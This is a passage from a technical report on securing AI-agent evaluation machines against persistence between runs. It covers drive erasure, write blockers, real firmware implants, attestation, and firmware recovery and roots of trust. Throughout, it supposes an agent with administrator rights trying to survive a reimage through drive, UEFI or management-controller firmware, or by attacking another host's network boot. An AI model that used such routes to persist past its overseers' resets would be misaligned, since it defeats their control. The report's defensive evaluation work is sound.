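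The evidence for that explanation is weak. King and Vidas (2011) objected in *Empirical analysis of solid state disk data retention* that Bell and Boddington had used one drive, one operating system (Windows XP) and files of only 10 kilobytes. Bonetti, Viglione and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in *Black-box forensic and antiforensic characteristics of solid-state drives* with the same model of drive, firmware, operating system and scripts, but could not reproduce the result. They never found out why, even with help from Bell and Boddington.

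The evidence is better for erasure that starts with the operating system. The operating system uses a command called TRIM ("deallocate" in NVMe) to tell the drive which blocks it no longer needs. *What TRIM, DRAT, and DZAT Really Mean for SSD Forensics* (Afonin, 2025) explains that the operating system controls when to send this command. The drive's firmware then controls when to erase the blocks. If somebody attaches a write blocker after the command but before the erasure, the drive can still erase the blocks as soon as it has power.

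King and Vidas tested how TRIM affects data recovery by deleting a 650-megabyte file and a 900-kilobyte file from 15 flash drives, made by ten manufacturers, and trying to recover them. Six of the drives supported the TRIM command. Under Windows 7, which used it, they recovered almost nothing of the large file from those six drives and at most about a quarter of the small one. Under Windows XP, which did not, they could recover nearly everything after an ordinary deletion. But when they formatted the drives under a version of Linux without TRIM, recovery of the large file ranged from nothing to everything. They thought differences in the drives' background cleaning probably explained such results, so some drives may erase data without TRIM.

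All of these experiments concern deleted or formatted data, so they give no reason to expect a working drive to change files still in use. But a digest of a whole flash drive can change as the drive clears old blocks, so an evaluator should compute the reference digest from the image file alone.

### Protecting the reference drive

A write blocker should prevent a suspect tool host from changing the contents of a reference drive, so the drive can be used on the next machine. The blocker does not protect the installation in progress, which still relies on the tool host's start-up firmware.

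The blocker is a small computer and becomes part of the trusted computing base. Some blockers can be switched to allow writing. Touchpoint's *Tableau Forensic PCIe Bridge* describes one with an internal switch for this, and OpenText sells a version of another blocker that comes set to allow writing and looks different only in its yellow case. An agent can't move a switch inside a case, but staff can pick up the wrong device. Manufacturers also provide firmware updates for blockers, and an evaluator should find out whether the attached computer can install them, since an agent might then use the blocker to persist after the machine is reset.

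### Keeping evidence before a reset

Reimaging a tool host destroys most of the evidence of what an agent did there. If something looks wrong, the evaluator should cut the power before anyone deletes files or formats the drive. This stops the drive from erasing data in the background, but also loses the contents of main memory. The evaluator then moves the drive to a clean, isolated computer, attaches it through a write blocker, copies all of its visible contents and records a digest of the copy.

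Copying should start soon after the drive has power again, because any pending erasure can resume. Leaving the drive unpowered is less risky, but Bonetti and colleagues warn that flash memory near the end of its life can lose data after several days without power.

Copying a drive takes little enough time and storage to do routinely. At 330 megabytes a second, the top speed Touchpoint gives for its blocker, copying a 64-gigabyte drive takes a little over three minutes and a one-terabyte drive about 50. Full copies of 64-gigabyte drives from all 122 runs in AISI's July evaluation would fill 7.8 terabytes before compression.

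After a serious incident, it's better to keep the original drive and put a new one in the tool host, because the copy leaves out the spare flash and the drive's firmware, which an investigator might want later. Reading the flash chips directly is slow and uncertain. When Bonetti and colleagues tried it with inexpensive clips, they got an incomplete, fragmented file.

Neither the copy nor its digest can show that the drive's firmware is sound. The firmware produces every response that passes through the blocker, so it could return clean data to an investigator and different data to the tool host. Attackers have altered drive firmware in real operations, so a clean copy doesn't make a suspect drive safe to reuse.

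### What physically enforces other kinds of protection

Reference media can also have their own write protection. Its reliability depends mainly on which component refuses the write and whether software on the attached computer can influence that component.

| Protection | What stops a write | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only setting in the operating system | Software on the attached computer | An agent with administrator rights changes the setting |
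| Tab on an SD card | The card reader or the operating system, if either checks the tab | The reader or the software ignores the tab |
| Hardware write blocker | The blocker's firmware | The firmware passes an unusual command |
| Switch that signals a drive's controller | The drive's firmware | The firmware has a flaw, or somebody has altered it |
| Switch wired to the write-protect pin of the flash chip | The chip's own circuits | Somebody moves the switch, or the wiring is faulty |
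| Finalised write-once disc in a disc recorder | The recorder's firmware; existing marks are also permanent | The recorder burns over the data and ruins it |
| Write-once disc in a read-only drive | A laser too weak to burn the disc | Somebody puts the disc in a recorder |

The tab on an SD card is the most misleading of these because it looks like a physical lock. It is a piece of plastic with no connection to the card's circuits. A switch in the reader detects the tab's position, and the card will accept a write if the reader sends one, even when the tab is set to lock.

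USB drives with a write-protect switch are harder to judge because a buyer usually can't tell whether the switch signals the controller or cuts off writing at the chip. Kanguru sells several and advertises them as protection against infected computers. NIST's *Write-Protected Drives* (2020) recommends testing them with the same suite as write blockers. These tests show which commands a drive rejects but not which component rejects them, so the evaluator still needs the circuit diagram or the manufacturer's word.

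If the reference image fits on a write-once disc, a read-only optical drive protects it from writes better than a blocker does. Finalising the disc marks it as complete, and recorders normally will not add data to it afterwards. A rewritable disc is unsuitable because a recorder can erase it even after finalisation. For larger images, an evaluator can use a blocker with a short allow-list and check the image's digest on a clean computer after each use.

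## Which real attacks have survived a disk wipe?

Attackers have hidden code, known as implants, in start-up firmware, drive firmware and management controllers, which a disk wipe does not reach. Public reports since 2015 describe at least six such implants from real attacks. Researchers have also planted a harmless change to test whether an operator's cleaning would remove it. Other reports describe only a flaw that could let someone install an implant, which is weaker evidence that anyone has done so.

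### Start-up firmware

Most current computers have start-up firmware that follows a standard called UEFI. The firmware is stored in a chip on the motherboard, where it is difficult to inspect or repair, according to HITB's *Discovery of new UEFI rootkit exposes an ugly truth*.

In September 2018 ESET announced the first UEFI implant found in a real attack. ESET's *LoJax* (2018) attributes it with high confidence to Sednit, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. The attackers first needed access to the computer, and they could install the implant only if the firmware chip's protection was weak or misconfigured. LoJax remained even if the owner reinstalled Windows or replaced the drive. To remove it, the owner had to rewrite the firmware by hand, which The Hacker News (2018) called a very delicate process, or replace the motherboard.

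The name comes from LoJack, a commercial anti-theft product that Sednit had altered. LoJack was already marketed for its ability to survive a reinstallation, which it did through a module in the firmware of many laptops.

The security company Kaspersky published the next three cases. In *MosaicRegressor*, it described the first as the second publicly known case of an attacker using malicious UEFI firmware. The table combines the two companies' findings with details from Dark Reading, Duo's *MoonBounce UEFI malware uncovered in targeted attack*, and Paganini's *CosmicStrand, a new sophisticated UEFI firmware rootkit linked to China* (2022).

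| Implant and year of report | Who was blamed | Known victims | Access needed first | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoJax, 2018 | Sednit | A few government organisations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe | A foothold on the machine and weak chip protection | ESET was investigating altered copies of LoJack |
| MosaicRegressor, 2020 | An unidentified group, probably Chinese-speaking | Two, in a wider campaign against diplomats and charities with links to North Korea | Not established | Kaspersky's firmware scanner |
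| MoonBounce, January 2022 | APT41, a group linked to the Chinese state | One, which Kaspersky did not name | Not established | Logs from the same scanner |
| CosmicStrand, July 2022 | An unidentified Chinese-speaking group | Computers in China, Russia, Iran and Vietnam | Not established | Kaspersky's antivirus software |

All four implants could survive a complete overwrite or replacement of the disk, and the remedies for LoJax apply to the others too. Nobody has established how the attackers installed the other three, so it is unclear whether they needed physical access to the machine. LoJax is the most useful case for an evaluator because it shows that software alone can install such an implant on a badly protected motherboard.

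Eclypsium's *Protecting your organization from MosaicRegressor and other UEFI implants* reports that the MosaicRegressor implant reused much of an earlier one belonging to Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The Hacking Team code had been public since 2015, and Eclypsium warned that others could also build on it.

CosmicStrand affected Asus and Gigabyte motherboards with one particular chipset, which came out between 2013 and 2015. ITPro's *Researchers uncover 'mysterious' Windows rootkit being actively exploited since 2016* suggests that these boards may have shared a vulnerability. Most of them are no longer on sale, but an evaluator who buys cheap second-hand tool hosts could still get one.

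### Bootkits that stay on the disk

A bootkit also runs before the operating system, but many bootkits keep their code on the disk, where a full overwrite removes it. BlackLotus is the best-known example. ITPro's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit can break into fully patched Windows 11 PCs* reports that sellers advertised it in October 2022 for about $5,000, and ESET published the first analysis in 2023.

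BlackLotus gets past Secure Boot, the UEFI firmware check that blocks software without a trusted signature. According to NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023), Microsoft had fixed the faulty boot loader, the program that starts Windows, but its patches did not revoke trust in the old copies. A fully updated machine could therefore still accept a faulty copy. The attacker first needs administrator rights or physical access.

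Attackers were still exploiting the same gap in 2026. In October Kaspersky described BlackX, a bootkit that closely resembles BlackLotus, and said its operators had targeted diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan early in the year. The company suspects APT41. The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026) reports that the attackers had administrator rights before they installed the bootkit. Administrators have to withdraw trust from the old boot loaders by hand, and Kaspersky's researchers think few organisations realised how important this was.

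An evaluator who reimages only the main Windows partition would miss part of either bootkit, because some of its files are in the small partition the computer boots from. BlackX also adds a signing key to the ones the machine trusts. Computers normally keep these keys in their firmware settings, so after finding a bootkit the evaluator should restore those settings as well as the disk.

### Drive firmware

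The main evidence of attacks on drive firmware comes from Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015), a report on a very capable group of spies. The group had a module that could reprogram the firmware of drives from more than a dozen manufacturers. Kaspersky reported that the reprogrammed firmware survived formatting the drive and reinstalling the operating system, and gave the attackers a hidden storage area on the drive.

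Kaspersky did not name a country, but news reports blamed the US National Security Agency (Woodward, 2015, *Malware infecting hard disk firmware remained hidden for 15 years*). Some evidence supports this attribution. EFF notes that Reuters quoted an anonymous former NSA employee who said the agency had developed the malware, and a leaked NSA catalogue describes a product that used hard-drive firmware to persist.

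The installers were Windows programs, so the attackers must already have been running code on the victim's computer. trulycrisp's *Drive Firmware Security* dates one installer to June 2010 and another to May 2013, and says nobody has publicly documented the firmware they installed. It is therefore uncertain what the altered drives did. Ordinary security products could not detect the change, according to Softpedia's *Security researchers are still to find hard evidence* (2015). An owner who suspects such an implant should replace the drive.

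An intelligence agency might get confidential help from manufacturers, but an attacker doesn't necessarily need it. In *Implementation and implications of a stealth hard-drive backdoor* (2013), Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues compromised the firmware of an ordinary commercial drive using only public information and their own analysis of the device. The altered drive could replace data as the computer wrote it, and it was less than 1% slower than a normal one, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything. This was a laboratory demonstration on one drive, and it doesn't show how many current drives would accept altered firmware.

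In *Indestructible malware by Equation cyberspies is out there*, Kaspersky tried to calm the alarm over its discovery by predicting that such attacks would remain extremely rare. No later public case is as well known, but these attacks are hard to detect, so it is difficult to tell whether the prediction was right.

### Management controllers

The closest published parallel to reusing a tool host is Cloudborne, a test that the firmware security company Eclypsium made public in February 2019. It concerned "bare-metal" cloud servers, which are whole physical machines that a provider rents to one customer at a time and cleans between customers.

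Eclypsium's researchers rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer service, changed a single bit of its management controller's firmware, which did no harm, and added a user account to the controller. They then returned the server and rented it again from a different account (The Register, 2019). IBM's cleaning had removed the added user account but left the altered firmware in place.

Eclypsium started as a paying customer with full control of the machine, much as an agent with administrator rights would, so it did not need to break in. The operator then cleaned the machine without restoring its firmware and passed it on. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) warned that a rented server could pass through dozens of such customers.

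IBM issued a firmware update and rated the flaw as low in severity, according to SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component*. Eclypsium disputed how well the fix worked, saying it still had unauthorised access on 26 February even though the firmware had reportedly been rewritten, Tech Monitor reported. Eclypsium also argued that the whole industry was neglecting firmware. It had a commercial interest in that claim, but its test supports it for at least one large provider.

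A controller implant called iLOBleed came to light in December 2021. Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, found it in iLO, the management controller in Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reports that attackers had used it to erase the servers of Iranian organisations. Because the implant was in the controller, it could survive the wipes it carried out. Nobody has established who was behind it, but SecurityWeek thought it was probably a sophisticated, organised group.

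The attackers appear to have got in through flaws that were already public. HPE said it had fixed the relevant flaw in 2017 and only the fourth version of iLO was affected. An Amnpardaz employee replied in the HPE forum discussion *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022) that Amnpardaz had seen attacks on fully patched servers of several generations, but had found the lasting implant only in the fourth version. The two accounts therefore agree on where the implant could persist, but not on whether updates were enough to keep attackers out.

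Owners could not rely on a firmware update to remove iLOBleed. The implant secretly blocked updates while showing the administrator a false upgrade, according to Hulshof, in *DIVD-2021-00039*. It also displayed an outdated picture of the controller's web page, which an attentive administrator might have noticed. To remove the implant, an owner would have to rewrite the controller's memory chip from outside or replace the motherboard.

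In June 2025 CISA (2025) added a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's management controller firmware, to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first management controller flaw on the list. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, lets an attacker take control without logging in, and Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) gives its severity as 10 out of 10. CISA's notice identifies no attackers or victims and mentions no implant. The listing is good evidence that attackers target management controllers, but it doesn't show that anything they left there survived a disk wipe.

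The flaw is in the part of the controller's software that communicates with the server. Unplugging the controller's network port blocks remote attackers, but on many servers an agent with administrator rights could still reach the controller through its internal connection to the server.

Supermicro, which makes many of the servers used for AI, had trouble fixing a different weakness. Its controllers are supposed to reject firmware that Supermicro has not approved. In January 2025 it fixed a flaw in that check, but researchers at the security company Binarly found a way around the fix. Ivanov (2025) reported in September that they had also found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, which could defeat the controller's root of trust as well. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* then described another incomplete fix.

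An attacker would need administrator access to the controller, or would need to trick someone who had it. The official record for one of the two flaws reported in September lists no known exploitation. Still, an evaluator who bought one of these servers for its root of trust would have had less protection than the specification described.

### Flaws found in 2026

*A 13-year-old flaw* (Plumb, 2026) reported in late July 2026 that more than 36,000 controllers on the public internet shared an old vulnerability. In early August, the security company runZero disclosed over a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. Its scans found 86,000 controllers reachable from the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. In September, runZero also disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source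 controller system.

These figures count machines that may be vulnerable to attack, and nobody has shown how many contain an implant. The reports do not cover accelerator firmware, so the figures cannot be applied to it.

A flaw in start-up firmware matters more directly to reimaging. It is in EDK II, the open-source code that most manufacturers use to build their UEFI firmware. It affects the part that starts a computer over a network, which operators often use to reimage many servers at once. The project published the flaw in October 2026 and rated its severity 9.5 out of 10. AI models had already found it at Google in May and at Anthropic in September, in code that dated from 2008.

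The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's researchers used the flaw in a laboratory to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still on. An attacker has to reach the machine over the network during the short time when it is starting over the network. Crashing the machine is then easy, but running code also requires knowledge of its exact firmware. The flaw does not itself leave anything behind in the firmware. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports no known real attacks as of 2 December.

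If several tool hosts share a network, however, one that an agent still controls might interfere while another is being reset. An evaluator can avoid this by reimaging from a disc and switching off network booting. The vulnerable code has been corrected, but each manufacturer has to build the fix into its own firmware, and Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach working machines. The affected package had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023.

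### How rare is firmware persistence?

The Equation Group's drive firmware, the four UEFI implants and iLOBleed make six implants in about eleven years, which is very few compared with ordinary malware. Researchers or the press have linked three of them to states: LoJax to Russia, MoonBounce to China and the drive firmware to the United States. The other three have no firm attribution. States may be behind those too, but Packet Storm's *Discovery Of New UEFI Rootkit Exposes An Ugly Truth* mentions possible ties between CosmicStrand and cryptocurrency-mining malware, which would point to criminals.

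Better protection was available for at least two of the six targets. LoJax needed a firmware chip with weak or misconfigured protection. According to Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant*, the servers in which Amnpardaz found iLOBleed had controllers without a hardware root of trust, but HPE's next generation had one. Even the newer servers could be at risk if an attacker could reinstall older firmware. CosmicStrand's motherboards were old, and Kaspersky wrote in *More elusive and more persistent*, its announcement of MoonBounce, that manufacturers were only gradually adopting technologies that protect start-up firmware. It is unclear from the public accounts what protection was missing in the other cases. An evaluator with new, properly configured machines therefore probably faces less risk than these victims did, although Supermicro's repeated repairs show that the protections can also have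 flaws.

These implants seem rare partly because detection is poor. Kaspersky added a firmware scanner to its products in early 2019 and reported three of the four UEFI implants over the next three and a half years. One of the three, CosmicStrand, had been in use since late 2016. The Chinese company Qihoo360 had described an earlier variant in 2017, but most Western security companies took no notice. In Kaspersky's *CosmicStrand*, a company researcher wondered what newer tools similar attackers might have developed that no one had found.

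UEFI implants are probably uncommon on ordinary computers, because antivirus companies scan for them and have found only four. MosaicRegressor's firmware implant was found on only two machines and MoonBounce's on one. This argument is much weaker for drives and management controllers, which ordinary antivirus software cannot inspect properly. Nobody has a sound estimate of how many of those contain unwanted code.

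Past attackers also had less need to alter firmware than an agent on a tool host would have. Most victims rarely wipe their disks, so an attacker who controls the operating system can usually stay there without having to alter a chip, which is harder. An evaluator who reimages the machine after every run removes that easier option, and firmware becomes one of the few places where an agent could leave something for the next run. The rarity of firmware changes in ordinary attacks is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent might try to make them.

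## How can firmware be protected, checked and restored?

A manufacturer can design a server to reject unapproved firmware, record what it loads at start-up, and restore a clean copy if the firmware has changed. These protections all rely on some part of the machine that an agent can't alter. An evaluator who isn't sure that part is secure can rewrite the firmware chip from outside, without relying on the suspect machine.

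### Three duties for every device

The standard guidance is Special Publication 800-193, which NIST released in May 2018. It calls for protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur, and recovering from them. Earlier NIST guidance dealt only with start-up firmware. Regenscheid (2017) notes in the public draft, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, that a computer may contain tens or hundreds of small processors with firmware. The draft covers management controllers, drives, network cards and graphics chips, and also lists power supplies and fans.

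Under the draft, a "protected" machine resists changes to its firmware but may have no way to repair it. A "recoverable" machine can detect and repair damage, and a "resilient" one meets all the guidelines. Each label requires every critical device in the machine to qualify, so a buyer should ask which devices a manufacturer's claim covers. A device that is too simple to check its own firmware can rely on another, such as the management controller, but only if the second device meets the guidelines itself.

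Each duty starts from a root of trust. The draft says people have to trust this component partly because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". Many servers already have some of the necessary parts. *Signed Recovery*, a page from an online guide to UEFI, lists Intel's BIOS Guard for protection and Boot Guard for detection, and notes that EDK II includes a way to recover from corrupted firmware.

### Protection: signatures, locks and pins

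Suppose a tool host keeps its start-up firmware in a flash chip on the motherboard, and an agent with administrator rights tries to install an altered version. The usual defence is a digital signature. The manufacturer computes a digest of each firmware version and signs it with a private key, a number that nobody else has. The host stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. Before the host accepts an update, a program in its existing firmware recomputes the digest and checks the signature. The agent's version fails this check because the agent can't sign it without the private key.

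This works only while the private key stays secret and the server's public key and checking program stay intact. Somebody who steals the private key can sign altered firmware that the server will accept. An agent that can replace the server's public key with its own can do the same without stealing the private key. Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* therefore counts the public key among the contents of the flash chip that need protection. The checking program can also be flawed, as Supermicro's repeated repairs showed.

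Old firmware is another problem, because its signature stays valid after somebody finds a flaw in it. The 2017 draft requires devices to be able to block unauthorised returns to a version with a known weakness. It also calls for manufacturers to plan for a stolen private key. If the public key in the server is replaceable, the manufacturer can switch to a new key pair, but according to the draft, a replaceable key may be easier to tamper with. A permanent key avoids that risk, but the design then needs another defence against a stolen private key.

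A signature check doesn't protect firmware if software can bypass it and write directly to the flash chip. Most motherboards can lock regions of the chip against writing until the next restart. The start-up firmware has to set this lock at every start, before it runs any other software. If it fails to do so or sets the lock incorrectly, a program with administrator rights may be able to overwrite the firmware directly. LoJax needed such a weakness. The draft requires the lock to be on permanently or to take effect before any code outside the update mechanism runs.

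Many flash chips also have a write-protect pin, which an operator can hold at a fixed voltage with a jumper or switch. On common chips, the pin only locks the setting that determines which regions are read-only, so the operator has to choose those regions before fixing the pin. Some chips reuse the pin to carry data in their fastest mode, which disables the protection. An operator should test the arrangement by trying to write to the chip and then comparing a digest of its contents with one recorded earlier.

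Software can't move a jumper, so the pin is a good defence against an agent. The draft relies on the same advantage when it allows a person at the machine to approve an update that lacks a valid signature, for example by pressing a button. It doesn't accept approval through a remote console or any signal that malware could imitate.

A lock or a pin usually cannot cover the whole chip, because the chip also stores settings that the machine needs to change. According to the draft, these settings are difficult to protect strongly because operating systems need access to some of them. Firmware can reject a setting in the wrong format, but software can still make changes that are "well-formed, but incorrect", such as choosing a different start-up disk. Even with a lock and a pin, the evaluator still has to compare the settings between runs.

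### Detection: measuring each stage of start-up

A server starts in stages, each of which loads the next. In a measured start-up, each stage computes a digest of the next one before running it and sends that digest to a security chip, usually a TPM (Trusted Platform Module). The chip doesn't store the digests separately. It combines each one with the value already in a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ digest)

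H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a fixed-length number, and ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. Software can add to the register this way but can't set it to an arbitrary value, and the register returns to its initial value only when the machine restarts.

In a toy version with small numbers, the register starts at 0. For each digest, the chip multiplies the register's value by 10, adds the digest, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. On the altered machine, the start-up firmware has a digest of 15 instead of 12.

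| Next stage | Digest on a clean machine | Register | Digest on the altered machine | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up firmware | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Boot loader | 7 | 30 | 7 | 60 |
| Kernel | 31 | 40 | 31 | 49 |

The final value differs even though the last two stages are identical. But with this toy rule, the altered firmware could hide the change by reporting 74 as the boot loader's digest, because 15 × 10 + 74 leaves a remainder of 30, as on the clean machine. SHA-256 prevents this, since nobody knows a practical way to find an input that would restore the clean value in the register.

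The code that first measures the start-up firmware is a weak point, because an agent that can alter this code can make it report the expected measurement whatever the firmware contains. Manufacturers therefore put the first code in read-only memory inside a chip, or have the processor check its signature. Nobody can fix a bug in code stored in read-only memory. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which the firmware's own measurements proved insufficient.

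A server can use both measurement and Secure Boot, since measurement alone doesn't stop altered firmware from running. Secure Boot blocks software without a trusted signature, but it isn't required to report what it loaded.

### What attestation tells an evaluator

To get an attestation, the evaluator's computer sends the tool host a fresh random number. The TPM signs that number together with its register values, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents an agent from replaying an answer it recorded before tampering with the machine. The evaluator's computer checks the signature and compares the register values with a list of approved ones. The signed answer is normally less than a kilobyte, so an air-gapped tool host can send it over a 9,600-baud serial line in about a second.

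The evaluator also has to know which TPM belongs to which machine, or an altered server could pass on a clean server's answer. The approved values must also come from a reliable source. If the evaluator records them from a second-hand machine when it arrives, any implant already there will be treated as approved.

An attestation shows which software the machine loaded, but that software may still have flaws. Servers with the 18-year-old bug in EDK II could have passed every check because their firmware was exactly what the manufacturer had shipped. The check can detect the faulty version once the evaluator removes it from the list of approved versions. An attestation also provides little information about what happened after loading. If an agent takes over a running kernel without loading a new file, the registers used for attestation may not change.

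It also covers only the components that are measured. In 2019, Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues found no standard, working method for graphics chips and network cards to report their firmware to an outside party.

### Recovery: a second copy or a programmer

Many servers keep a spare copy of their start-up firmware on another chip or in another part of the same chip. If a check fails at start-up, a small recovery program copies the spare over the damaged version. The 2017 draft says that an attack on the running firmware must not by itself prevent recovery, and recommends protecting the recovery program and the spare copy separately from the firmware in use. The server should also check the spare copy's signature before restoring it.

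Recovery from a local copy needs no network, so it suits an air-gapped machine. But if recovery starts only when the server detects damage, undetected changes will remain. The draft says administrators should be able to force a recovery, and an evaluator could do this after each run. The draft also warns that restoring the version an attacker has just defeated may lead to a cycle of attack and recovery. Where practical, the machine should save the altered firmware before overwriting it, because investigators may need it.

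All of these methods use some part of the suspect machine. A programmer, a small device that connects directly to a flash chip, avoids this:

1. Unplug the server and take the flash chip out of its socket, or attach a clip if the chip is soldered to the board.
2. Read the old contents onto a clean computer and keep them as evidence.
3. Erase the chip and write the reference firmware to it.
4. Read the chip back and compare its digest with the recorded one.
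5. Return the chip to the board and check its write protection.

Ordinary flash chips of this kind are much simpler than drives and normally have no rewritable firmware, so the read-back is strong evidence of what the chip contains. Reading the chip in a socket is better than using a clip, because a clip may also power the rest of the board and cause errors. The evaluator should save a reference copy of each machine's chip before any agent uses the machine, because the chip usually contains machine-specific details such as a serial number.

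Writing a 32-megabyte chip takes a few minutes, but reading it can take less than half a minute. An evaluator could therefore read the chip after each run and rewrite it only if the digest of the firmware region has changed. Reading the chip is also a better check than any report from the machine, because a device's report of its own firmware is only as trustworthy as the device, as Rutkowska (2015) observed in *State considered harmful*.

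The programmer restores one chip at a time. A management controller often has its own flash chip, which must be restored the same way. Firmware for a network card or an accelerator may be stored in a package that an evaluator can't access without the manufacturer's tools.

### Separate hardware as the root of trust

Large cloud companies have added their own security chips to servers. Google's Titan sits between the motherboard's firmware chip and the components that read from it, and checks the firmware before the main processor starts. In Amazon's Nitro system, a security chip on the motherboard controls access to the stored firmware. Amazon says a customer who rents the whole physical server can run any operating system on the main processor but cannot use that processor to rewrite the board's firmware. In both designs, the customer's software does not control which firmware may run or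 be changed.

Customers still have to take the cloud provider's word for much of this. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it was often unclear which protection a cloud used, and that no cloud let customers check the firmware themselves.

Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia started Caliptra in 2022 to make a root of trust that outsiders can inspect. Its circuit design and firmware are open source. According to the specification from the CHIPS Alliance (2025), an industry group for open chip designs, manufacturers build Caliptra into the processor or other main chip. It stores measurements of the code and settings that the chip loads and signs them with a key unique to that chip. It occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre and takes less than 200 milliseconds at start-up.

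The specification gives physical attack as the reason for putting it inside the chip. A reasonably skilled person with access to the board can defeat a separate security chip by placing a device on the wires between it and the flash memory. This risk matters to a cloud company with thousands of staff and suppliers, but much less to an evaluator defending against code, so a separate chip should be good enough for a tool host.

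The original Caliptra measured firmware and left updating and recovery to other parts of the server. Version 2.0, from July 2025, added a larger subsystem that handles both. In the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1*, Bryankel (2025) puts the full subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of which handle encryption and keys. Outside firms use mathematical methods to check parts of the design. The same version supports "attested secure erase" for drives that encrypt their own data. This should help with drives like the one in the 2011 tests that reported success after erasing nothing, although the evaluator would still rely on the drive's own root of trust.

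### What is public about accelerators

Outsiders can check very little of the firmware on an accelerator. In *Part II* of a study of hardware-based guarantees for AI development, Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain that each accelerator has components from several manufacturers, and that several of those components typically have their own firmware. Chips with signed start-up run only firmware that the manufacturer has approved, and chips with rollback protection also reject older versions. But the designs are generally proprietary, which makes it hard for an auditor to confirm that the firmware does what its maker says. A person with laboratory equipment can also defeat some signature checks, though an AI agent would not have access to that equipment.

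Nvidia's data-centre accelerators since the H100 can produce a signed report of their firmware measurements as part of their confidential computing feature. The owner can compare the measurements with reference values from Nvidia. A match shows that the accelerator reports approved firmware, but the owner has to rely on Nvidia for the root of trust, the reference values and the quality of the firmware.

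Caliptra may eventually make such reports easier to examine. Its scope includes data-centre graphics chips and other accelerators, as well as drives, network cards and management controllers. The specification lists commitments to use it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server products, but none from Nvidia, which helped to found the project. The CHIPS Alliance announced speakers from Nvidia, Intel, Marvell and the other founders for talks on Caliptra and related work at an October 2026 conference. The announcement shows continued interest, but it doesn't establish whether a particular product contains Caliptra, which an evaluator needs to know.

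An evaluator who suspects an accelerator's firmware therefore has few options beyond the maker's update and attestation tools. This is another reason to keep accelerators out of the tool host unless the task requires them.

### Bolted: a checked server in under four minutes

Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues built Bolted so that people who rent physical servers could check a server's starting state themselves. It addresses the kind of carry-over between customers that Cloudborne exposed.

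When a customer requests a server, Bolted puts the server in an "airlock", a network that keeps it away from other customers' machines and from other servers awaiting a check. The server starts, records a measurement of each boot stage in its TPM and sends the signed result to a computer that the customer can control. If the values match the customer's list, Bolted moves the server to the customer's network. Otherwise, it moves the server to an isolated pool of rejected machines.

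Where the hardware allowed it, the researchers replaced most of the start-up firmware with LinuxBoot, a small open-source system based on Linux. Anyone who builds it from the same source code gets an identical file, so a customer can read the code, build it and check that the server runs that version. The researchers also modified LinuxBoot to clear the server's memory before another customer's software can start.

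With Bolted, each server loads its operating system from a volume on a storage server instead of its local disk, and typically reads less than 1% of the image. This saves the time needed to copy the image and erase it afterwards. The table gives the time to prepare one server. The last figure is calculated from the paper's statement that Bolted was 1.6 times as fast.

| Set-up | Time |
|---|---|
| LinuxBoot, no attestation | Under 3 minutes |
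| LinuxBoot with attestation | Under 4 minutes |
| Ordinary UEFI firmware with attestation and encryption | About 7 minutes |
| Foreman, a common installation system, with no security checks | About 11 minutes |

Attestation added about 25% to the preparation time. LinuxBoot saved more time than attestation added, because it finished its initial hardware checks in 40 seconds, compared with about four minutes for the ordinary firmware. Preparation times stayed roughly flat for up to eight servers at once but rose sharply at 16, partly because the prototype had only one airlock.

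Customers who didn't trust the cloud company could also encrypt their disk and network traffic, which slowed their work much more. Calculations that needed little communication took about 18% longer, a large sorting task about 30% longer, and a file-system test in a virtual machine about 50% longer. One calculation that communicated constantly took three times as long. An evaluator who owns the servers and runs them on a closed network can avoid most of this slowdown, since there is no outside provider to hide the data from.

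Bolted could also keep checking a server after start-up. In one test, the researchers ran a script that was not on the approved list. The system detected it in under a second and cut the server off from the others within about three seconds. Checking against an approved list would be hard to use on a tool host, where an agent is supposed to write and run new programs all the time.

The timings come from a prototype, and the 16-server cluster used simulated TPMs with realistic delays. Still, the timings are good evidence that checking start-up firmware before every run is practical. If all 122 runs in AISI's July evaluation had needed a four-minute start, the starts would have taken about eight hours of machine time in total, spread over all the tool hosts.

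The guarantee has a large gap because Bolted does not check firmware in management controllers, drives, graphics chips or network cards, and assumes that nobody can rewrite the start-up firmware remotely through the management controller. It would probably have accepted the server in the Cloudborne test, because the change was in the management controller.

### A computer that stores nothing

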